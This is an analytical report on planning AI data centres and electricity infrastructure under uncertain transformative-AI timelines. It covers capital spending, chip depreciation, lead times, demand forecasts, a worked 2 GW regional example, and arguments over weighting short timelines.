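# Planning data centres and power grids when the arrival of transformative AI is uncertain

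## What is being built and how long the commitments last

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. "Compute" means both those chips and the capacity to run them. The industry measures a campus by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). Before the AI boom, data centres typically stayed under 100 MW. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI training campuses now range from 300 MW to 10 GW, and some 2 GW sites are already partly operating.

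Much of this building is based on expectations about how AI will develop. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, best given as a probability distribution. Informed timelines for transformative AI range from 2027 to the late 2030s and beyond. Power plants and transmission lines last beyond most of those dates, so whoever orders them today will still be paying for them when the forecasts have proved right or wrong.

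### Spending and construction in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year totals $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Totals for other groups of firms are similar. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026) puts the fourteen largest listed operators near $750 billion. The series in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

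The companies are struggling to pay for this out of income. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year. Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The IEA concludes that the investment has grown too large for company balance sheets, which makes the pace of building sensitive to investor sentiment in the capital markets.

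Arnold reports that 23.1 GW of data centre capacity was under construction at 831 sites worldwide at the end of September 2025, including 15.9 GW in the United States. These figures cover data centres of every kind. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 AI sites, with 15.7 GW of capacity for the computers alone and 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. These sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, but the grid has to be able to supply their peak demand. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

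### From the chip to the transmission line

Chips account for most of the capital cost and have the shortest life. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for chips and other IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares estimates of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia; Bernstein suspects that Nvidia had future generations of chips in mind. The lead time, from deciding to build something to being able to use it, depends partly on high-end memory, which takes one to two years to obtain. Alphabet gives its servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years.

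The building shell, cooling and wiring around the chips cost about $11.3 billion per gigawatt in 2026, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. Epoch AI's figure is $14 billion, which also includes land. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI data summarised in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Alphabet depreciates its data centres over seven to forty years. The range is presumably wide because pumps and chillers wear out long before walls do.

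A substation then lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the campus can use. Its transformers cost little compared with the chips and last for decades, but buyers wait two to three years for them. The wait for gas turbines is five years. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* reports both wait times, citing the IEA.

Gas plants have also become much more expensive to build. GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025) documents that their capital cost has risen significantly across the United States. The specific figures here come from a weaker source, the blog The Million Dollar Way (2025), which cites the trade journal Utility Dive. It puts a combined-cycle plant (the efficient kind that also uses its exhaust heat) at $2.2–2.5 billion per gigawatt, nearly three times the earlier $824–875 million. The investment bank Lazard also reports rising costs and says recent quotes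 are higher than the costs in its own 2026 study. US government estimates, set out in the EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), assume that such a plant recovers its cost over 30 years.

Nuclear plants take longer still and cost several times as much. Utility Dive reports Lazard's 2026 cost range for nuclear power as $175–255 per megawatt-hour, against $51–129 for combined-cycle gas. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so it must earn $1.4–2.0 billion a year to cover those costs. Most of that repays capital, which implies a construction cost above $10 billion per gigawatt. Data centre companies had conditional or firm agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, but the IEA does not expect the first of these before about 2030.

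The transmission line comes last in this chain and often determines when a data centre can start operating. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that new generation and transmission take three to seven years, while a campus can be built within 12 to 24 months. A line's cost depends more on distance and terrain than on its capacity.

| Layer | Lead time | Working life | Rough cost per GW |
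|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 1–2 years for high-end memory | about 6 years, in dispute | $30 billion |
| Shell, cooling, wiring | 1–3.6 years | 7–40 years | $11–14 billion |
| Substation and transformers | 2–3 years | several decades | small beside the rest |
| Gas plant | 5 years for the turbine | 30 years or more | $2.2–2.5 billion |
| Nuclear plant | longer than gas; first small reactors about 2030 | 40–60 years | above $10 billion |
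| Transmission line | 3–7 years | several decades | varies with distance |

A utility that waits until construction of the campus starts may therefore deliver power years late, while one that starts earlier risks building for a customer who never comes. Some developers try to avoid the wait by generating power on site. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, they have proposed 70 GW of on-site generation and have 5.6 GW under construction. This is expensive because, the IEA calculates, a developer must install 30–70% more gas capacity than the campus demands to keep the supply reliable. The turbines also come from the same queue.

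### How long does an AI chip last?

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years in which its owner expects to use it. A company that buys $30 billion of hardware and assumes six years of use records a cost of $5 billion a year. If it assumes three years, it records $10 billion a year. The company spends the same cash either way, but its reported profit is very different. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) recorded that Alphabet's depreciation had reached $5.6 billion a quarter in late 2025, up 41% in a year. Alphabet's quarterly capital spending has more than doubled since then.

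The argument for a short life is that a chip can lose its value while it still works. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so where electricity is scarce, an owner may gain by replacing working chips. The argument for a long life is that compute is scarce, so old chips can still be used for less demanding tasks. Chittum quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. The argument for a long life currently has better evidence, but it holds only while the shortage lasts, so assuming a six-year life means making a forecast about AI. Nobody has yet seen how a glut would affect the value of this generation of chips.

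The sums are large. Epoch AI models the full yearly cost of a 1 GW data centre, turning each purchase price into an annual cost by means of a capital recovery factor:

factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. At an illustrative r of 10%, the factor is 0.40 for a three-year life and 0.21 for a seven-year life, so the shorter life nearly doubles the annual charge. In the model, the whole data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven; the central case is $8.5 billion. Electricity is a small part of this, at roughly $0.6 billion a year given the model's inputs (1 GW of servers, 14% overhead, 71% utilisation, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour). An owner with these costs therefore cares far more about how soon power is available than about its price.

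Losses from a short chip life would fall first on the neoclouds, young companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit, told Utility Dive that they are the most at risk if demand for AI services drops. Chip life also matters for the grid, because a campus's owner can decide to stop, shrink or move before installing each new set of chips. If chips last six years, a campus needs five sets over the 30 years a gas plant takes to pay for itself.

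### Who makes the commitments

Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and raised the plan to 5 GW in 2026. According to Xie and colleagues, the utility Entergy Louisiana will supply it from three new gas units totalling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power. The regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, approved the plants, and Meta has contracted to cover their revenue requirement, which is the amount a utility must collect to recover its costs and earn its allowed profit.

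Meta is less firmly committed to the data centre itself. Its lease runs for four years from 2029, and it can renew up to a total of twenty. It has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports these terms, citing the Wall Street Journal. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payout unlikely.

Other projects divide the roles differently. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the AI lab OpenAI are building the 1.2 GW Stargate campus, which has on-site turbines as well as a grid connection. Governments also make commitments, often by giving up revenue. The Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* notes that Virginia's tax exemptions for data centres run through 2035. With the landowner, the construction contractor and the lenders, a project has seven or more parties whose schedules must fit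 together. Latitude Media (2025) points out that if one of them is late, the whole project is delayed.

Capital spending shows only part of what the companies have promised. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy servers, power or buildings later, and it stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers (Sean, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, 2026). Alphabet had $924 billion of these commitments at the end of September 2026. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have promised more than $3 trillion, made up of $1.9 trillion in purchases and $1.3 trillion in future lease payments, according to Bloomberg figures reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). This total needs some care because the companies count commitments differently and part of it pays for consumer hardware and licensed content. Some payments are due soon, but Meta will pay some of its leases over as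 long as 30 years.

### Five-year customers, twenty-year assets

Large cloud companies prefer short contracts for compute and power, often five years, while power assets need financing over twenty. Latitude Media reports that Peter Nulsen, of the infrastructure investor Generate Capital, said he could perhaps underwrite one renewal but would have to think much harder about two or three. Some of the customers are also young companies, so lenders used to judging regulated utilities must now judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic will still be paying in fifteen years.

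Each side has good reason for its preference. A buyer of compute does not know what chips or models it will want in six years. A utility recovers its costs slowly, and a regulator caps its profit. Bashir and colleagues report that US regulators allowed utilities an average return on equity of 9.7% in 2025, while the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft had operating margins of about 40%. These are different measures, but a cloud company that guesses right can earn enough to cover several bad guesses, which a utility cannot do with capped profits.

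The same gap exists in the compute business. Arnold finds that most neocloud contracts with the big cloud companies last five years, much less than the life of the assets behind them, while CoreWeave owes more than $56 billion in data centre rent over about ten years. Oracle has $260 billion of leases that have yet to start and will run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that their terms may not match its customers' contracts, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026). Some utilities now insist on longer terms through special tariffs. Dominion Energy in Virginia, for example, will require 14-year contracts from 2027.

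### A region and a 2 GW request

Consider an invented case, in which all the figures are illustrative. In 2027 a developer asks a region to supply a 2 GW campus. The new power plants and lines for it cost about $8 billion. At current prices, gas plants of that size would cost about $5 billion, and lines and substations would account for the rest. The campus itself would cost its owners between $60 billion and $73 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt for the servers and allowing for some of the 2 GW to go to cooling. The power supply is therefore a modest addition to the developer's bill, but one of the region's largest investments in a generation.

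Three futures are possible. In the surge, the campus needs all 2 GW from 2031. In the delay, it needs all 2 GW, but only from 2036. In the shortfall, it never needs more than 0.5 GW. Even if the utility bought a turbine immediately, in 2027, a five-year lead time would mean it arrived in 2032, a year too late for the surge, unless the utility found an earlier place in the queue.

If the region borrows the $8 billion over twenty years, starting in 2031, at 7.27%, the cost of capital in the EIA's estimates, it pays about $770 million a year. If the campus leaves after a five-year contract, the region still owes $6.9 billion, because the early payments go mostly to interest. If the campus renews twice and leaves after fifteen years, the region still owes $3.1 billion. In the delay scenario, the region pays some $3.9 billion before the campus draws any power. In the shortfall scenario, it carries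 the full debt for a customer that uses at most a quarter of what the region built. If the region declines the project and the surge scenario occurs, the campus and its tax revenue go to another region. A region that changes its mind in 2031 will probably wait until the mid-2030s for its plants and lines.

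## Why AI timelines do not settle how much compute will be needed

Even if planners knew when transformative AI would arrive, they could not work out from the date how many megawatts a campus requesting 2 GW will draw. Informed people also disagree about the date by decades, so planners cannot use it to decide whether to build at once, as they could if it were 2028, or wait, as they could if it were 2050.

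### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from a long record, as with house fires. They face uncertainty when the case is too unlike earlier ones for them to do either. A utility planning for hot summers deals mostly with risk because it has decades of temperature records, but it has no such record for the arrival of transformative AI.

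*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty more broadly, as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Including disagreement matters a good deal for power planning, because a developer, a utility, a regulator and a consumer group may each be confident in a different view and still have to reach one decision.

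Warren Walker and colleagues treat uncertainty as a scale. At the bottom, a single forecast with a small margin of error is good enough. Higher up, planners can list several futures and give each a probability, and above that they can only rank the futures by likelihood. Uncertainty is deep when they can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, or when they suspect that the list is incomplete. A region faces deep uncertainty if it can describe the surge, the delay and the shortfall but its experts cannot agree on which is most likely.

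### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

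The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

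This evidence is serious but has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tasks mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%.

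Other evidence makes it hard to dismiss short timelines as hype. Months before the METR report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Most forecasters had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

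Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord forecasts a much more demanding event, the arrival of AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could seize control of the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

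Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest expert survey earlier, in late 2023. They asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. For a separate question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two events sound almost the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The answers predate most of the progress that Todd describes, so the dates deserve little weight now, but the gap still shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

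In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions adapt slowly however capable the technology is. They therefore disagree with the AI Futures Project not only about the date but also about the model of how AI changes the economy, which is one sign of deep uncertainty.

Even close colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence disagree about AI timelines. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading AI company would keep in preference to its human software engineers. All three forecasts reached 10% probability in the first half of 2027, but they reached 90% in April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. A gas plant that the region orders now would still lack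 its turbines in April 2030 and would be past its 30-year payback period by October 2070.

### From a capability date to megawatts

Even if the region's planners knew when transformative AI would arrive, they would still need to know how quickly people will use it, how much electricity each task will take, what suppliers can build in time, and whether anyone will restrict it.

Organisations have often been slow to adopt new technologies. Factories took about four decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and a hospital or bank cannot hand its work to a new system in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this history, which gives good reason to expect ordinary commercial demand to lag behind AI capability. The history applies less well to AI developers, which can be the first to use their own systems. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could run thousands of copies without waiting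 for other organisations to change their procedures, and it would need chips to run both the copies and their experiments. Demand for compute could then jump even if the wider economy had changed little.

The effect of efficiency is harder to judge because it can raise electricity use as well as lower it. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, describe two periods. From 2010 to 2017, the use of digital services grew exponentially, but data centres' electricity use stayed roughly flat because of better cooling, larger facilities, and better hardware and software. From 2020 to 2024, efficiency kept improving, but demand grew faster and electricity use rose. A forecast extrapolated from the first period would have badly underestimated electricity use in the second.

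AI research adds another source of efficiency. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the capability of a model as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier represents how much more better algorithms get out of the same chips. If training compute grows at rate c and the multiplier at rate m, effective compute grows at c + m. To double that growth rate while c stays the same, the multiplier must grow at 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times its old rate. Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3 times is consistent with c being between half of m and equal to m.

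METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in capabilities at Anthropic, so capabilities can improve faster without a matching increase in power use. Power is still no less valuable, because in Cotra's account researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and faster researchers have more use for each chip.

The amount of power the developer needs depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves. Suppose, for illustration, that its customers need 1 GW in 2027 and will run eight times as many tasks in 2031. If the electricity per task halves every two years, it falls to a quarter, and the developer needs 1 × 8 ÷ 4 = 2 GW. If it halves every year, it falls to a sixteenth, and the developer needs 0.5 GW. Growth in use and the AI timeline are the same in both cases, yet the first produces the surge and the second the shortfall. Halving in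 a year would not be extraordinary, since researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. But customers also run more tasks when each one is cheaper. If the lower price led them to run 32 times as many tasks instead of eight, the developer would need 2 GW even with electricity per task halving every year.

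Physical bottlenecks can delay demand that would otherwise come early. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports waits of five to seven years for new gas turbines. It also describes the market run by PJM, which operates the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by roughly 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 525 MW of new capacity. High prices should draw in more supply, but each new plant lowers the price that its owner's other plants earn, so an investor may stop building while demand is still growing.

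In one model of the Texas electricity market, if data centre demand grows by 6 GW a year and nobody adds supply, the average wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in about ten years. Other customers cut their use more than data centres do, because the model assumes that data centre owners care less about price. However, a power bottleneck in one region may send a developer to another region that already has power, rather than delay the project. The first region would then have a shortfall in demand during a national surge.

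Deliberate limits on AI could remove any link between timelines and the amount of compute needed. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecast, but in the same post they call for one, starting with an industry-wide pause. So the people who expect a superhuman AI researcher soonest also have the strongest reason to press for limits, and a planner who accepts their date should not assume that construction will continue uninterrupted. The effect would depend largely on the kind of limit, because a cap on the largest training runs could still let everyday use of AI grow.

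### Surge, delay or shortfall from either date

Depending on how these four factors combine, early or late AGI can lead to any of the region's three futures. The stories in this table are invented, but each uses only mechanisms that have already appeared.

| Future | AGI by 2028 | No AGI before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Surge: 2 GW from 2031 | AI workers find customers as fast as firms can run them, and every site with power fills up | Ordinary AI products keep selling, and firms keep building for an AGI that they still expect |
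| Delay: 2 GW from 2036 | Turbines arrive late, or governments stop new clusters for some years and then allow them | Investors lose patience in 2029, and demand recovers in the 2030s |
| Shortfall: 0.5 GW at most | AI researchers raise efficiency so far that existing sites suffice, or the developer moves to a region with spare power | The developer fails, and cheaper models serve its customers from elsewhere |

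The six cells are not equally likely. An early date probably makes the surge more likely, because a machine that can do a skilled worker's job would justify using a great deal of electricity. Nobody has measured how much more likely, since the link depends on adoption, efficiency, construction and politics. Firms also do not buy compute in proportion to their optimism. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects powerful AI very soon but still argues for caution in buying compute, because a firm that is wrong about the date by a year could go bankrupt.

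### How far demand forecasts differ

Forecasters of electricity demand have to make assumptions about all of this, and their results differ widely. Fan and colleagues collect many of these forecasts. In the International Energy Agency's highest scenario, the world's data centres use more than 1,250 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, equivalent to about 143 GW of continuous demand. Another assessment, which assumes that governments everywhere adopt efficiency policies, puts the figure at only 250–370 TWh. Studies disagree even about past consumption, and this assessment also starts from a low estimate of 230 TWh for 2023.

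Wijnhoven and Paccou's scenarios put AI's electricity use at 100 TWh in 2025, 510–880 TWh in 2030 and 190–1,370 TWh in 2035. In the scenario with the lowest 2035 figure, use falls by more than 60% within five years, when a gas plant built to supply it would still have most of its debt to repay. Fan and colleagues project 1,800–5,000 TWh for all data centres in 2050, and find that uncertainty about growth and efficiency within the sector matters more than the differences between their five global socioeconomic scenarios.

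PJM's experience suggests that forecasts can be unreliable even for one grid over a few years. In 2021 it expected summer peak demand to grow by 0.3% a year, according to Behr (2026), in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. By January 2026 it expected 3.6% a year. Over ten years, the first rate adds 3% to the peak and the second adds 42%.

In its January forecast, PJM cut its demand estimate for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, but raised its ten-year growth rate from 3.1% to 3.6%, which gives about 222 GW by 2036, as Utility Dive reports. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*, the new forecast stays below the old one until at least 2032. Large customers account for about half of the cut for summer 2026, and weaker assumptions about the economy and electric cars explain the rest. For a region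 choosing between surge and delay, the revision is a small step towards delay, because PJM now expects less demand soon and more later.

Two reports from autumn 2026 differ even more. In September, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) described a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would be short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard. Seven weeks later, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that a special purchase of new capacity might shrink from 6,800 MW to 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers. The two findings are compatible, since the study's result assumes that growth continues and the utilities now expect less of it. But a region would make very different decisions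 depending on which report it used for planning.

### Requests for campuses that nobody will build

Part of the cut came from PJM becoming stricter about which projects to count, which had nothing to do with AI. A developer that wants power quickly can ask several utilities to supply the same campus and build wherever it can connect first. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) calls this "queue shopping". If the developer in the running example has asked for 2 GW in each of three regions, the regions' forecasts may together include 6 GW for a single 2 GW campus.

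The requests that disappear can add up to many gigawatts. Georgia Power's expected additions from large customers fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025. At AEP Ohio, requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the state's regulator approved a large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very big customers. For twelve years, data centres must pay for 85% of the energy they request, even if they use less. Many of the requests had probably cost little to make, and developers withdrew them once they had to commit to paying for the energy. Demand for AI did not halve in Ohio that year.

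Campuses that do get built often draw less power than their owners requested. Many planners assume that a data centre will use over 90% of its requested power on average. Bessasparis and colleagues examined meter data from one large utility's territory and found that only two data centres averaged above 90% of their own reported peak, and fewer than half averaged above 80%. The Californian utility PG&E found that its data centres peaked at about 67% of their rated load. At that ratio, the region's 2 GW campus would peak at about 1.34 GW. Data centres also take several years to fill up, so low demand in the first year is weak evidence of what demand will be in the tenth.

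PJM has tried to filter the projects in its forecast. It has no queue of its own for large customers and relies on what utilities submit (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). It therefore labels a project "firm" only if it has a service or construction commitment behind it, and only firm projects affect the auction in which PJM secures future capacity (PJM, 2026). It discounts the rest (PJM, *Load Forecast Report*, 2026). AEP Ohio counts only customers with signed agreements. Georgia Power instead gives each project a probability of choosing its territory, arriving on time and reaching full size, then runs thousands of simulations and uses the middle result.

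Counting only signed contracts excludes projects that will never be built, but it also excludes real projects that have not signed yet. Because the wait for turbines is five years, the utility may learn of those projects too late to have power ready for them. Simulation includes unsigned projects, but someone has to choose the probabilities, and utilities have little past data on AI campuses to base them on.

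### Can a careful Bayesian always give a number?

Georgia Power's method leads to an objection to the whole idea of deep uncertainty. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, a probability is a degree of belief, revealed by the bets a person would accept. On this view, a careful Bayesian, someone who holds such beliefs and updates them on evidence, can always state a probability, even without a long record of past AI booms. "Deep" uncertainty is then ordinary uncertainty with wider margins of error.

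Refusing to estimate the probability of a surge does not help either, because the decision whether to build implies a judgement about it. If, for illustration and ignoring the delay, the region gains $3 billion by building when the surge comes and loses $5 billion by building when it does not, then building pays on average only if the probability p of a surge satisfies 3p > 5(1 − p), or p > 62.5%. A region that builds to maximise its expected gain is therefore acting as if it believed a surge was more than 62.5% likely, even if it never says so.

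This is a good argument, and it defeats the claim that probabilities for AI demand are meaningless. It is weaker as advice to a region, because the theory describes one person's beliefs and a region includes many people with different beliefs. Suppose the developer's consultant puts the probability of the surge at 80% and a consumer advocate puts it at 30%, and neither has made a mistake. If the region weights them equally, the average is 55% and it should decline to build. If it gives the consultant twice the weight, the average is 63.3% and it should build. The dispute is then about the weights rather than AI, and Bayes' rule does not determine what the weights should be.

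Probabilities also depend on the model that produces them. Crosier and colleagues model data centres arriving in Texas at random times and in random sizes, with about 26 arriving each year and an average size of 0.225 GW. This captures the risk around a growth rate of 6 GW a year, but they chose that rate as a compromise between two versions of the Texas grid operator's figures, and running more simulations cannot show whether it is right. The AI Futures Project met the same problem. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress due to AI by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%, and they have not settled why it was wrong.

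A Bayesian can reasonably reply by assigning probabilities to the models as well, but the disagreement then becomes one about those probabilities. This also doesn't resolve differences in values. One party may fear blackouts most and another higher bills, so they could disagree about the campus even if they agreed on every probability.

Deep uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty in degree, and the difference depends on the decision. The region can test for deep uncertainty by checking whether its best choice changes across the range of probabilities that informed people defend. If the best choice is the same at 30% and at 80%, the region can use any probability in between without resolving the disagreement. Buying an inexpensive right to a site for a substation may well pass that test. Committing the full $8 billion fails it, because the best choice changes at 62.5%, which is within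 that range.

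## Which timelines should count most in a decision that lasts decades

Even if the region's experts agreed on a probability for every AI timeline, they would still have to decide how much each one should influence their plans. The simplest rule is to weight each timeline by its probability. Many people who work on AI safety think this gives short timelines too little weight, because the world is least prepared for them and extra effort would make more difference there. They developed this argument for research and policy work, and it applies only partly to power plants.

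### Why short timelines might deserve extra weight

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives an early formal version of the argument that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify. Its premises are that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, that each extra year of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before, and that many more people will have worked on AI's dangers if it arrives late. Only people working now can help if it arrives soon, so an extra year of work does more good in an early scenario than in a late one.

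Cotton-Barratt compares work for AI that arrives "soon" (S), within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later" (L), in 20 to 70 years:

value of S work ÷ value of L work = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (R_L ÷ R_S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant work done today would be to it, and R is all the work the problem will ever receive. R_L is in the numerator because of the model's assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, which makes the gain from one more unit of work proportional to 1/R. The median estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI, although the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

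The result is sensitive to both the estimates and the choice of model. The researchers' estimates of R_L ÷ R_S ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the product falls to 0.46, which favours work for later AI. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work in future, and it favours the later scenario by about half. He expects the truth to lie between the two models.

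Toby Ord accepts a moderate version of the argument. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he recommends hedging by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability warrants. He thinks governments do far too little of this. They cannot wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because it probably will not until transformative AI is almost here.

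But Ord also defends slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have any effect therefore has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, which reduces its expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. A slow project that is 25% better than the quick alternative makes up for that loss. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

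The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that most people should still focus on short timelines. The newsletter Multiplier condenses his reasons into two. Short timelines are more neglected, because world leaders and many others will join the effort if AI takes longer to arrive. They are also easier to plan for, because we probably already know which companies, techniques and politicians will matter.

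### Do short timelines really offer more leverage?

Leverage here means how much difference a given effort makes if a particular timeline proves right. The post in Multiplier shows how strongly it can affect a decision. In its example, someone is considering a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. Greenblatt's rough estimate is that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is the better choice. But when the post counts work before 2029 three times as heavily, starting at once scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

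Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the choice, so the decision depends on a number that nobody has measured. The post takes its multiplier of three from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and its author admits that the figure may be quite wrong.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that early scenarios don't always offer the most leverage. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give people time to learn, recruit and raise money. The effective altruism movement, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

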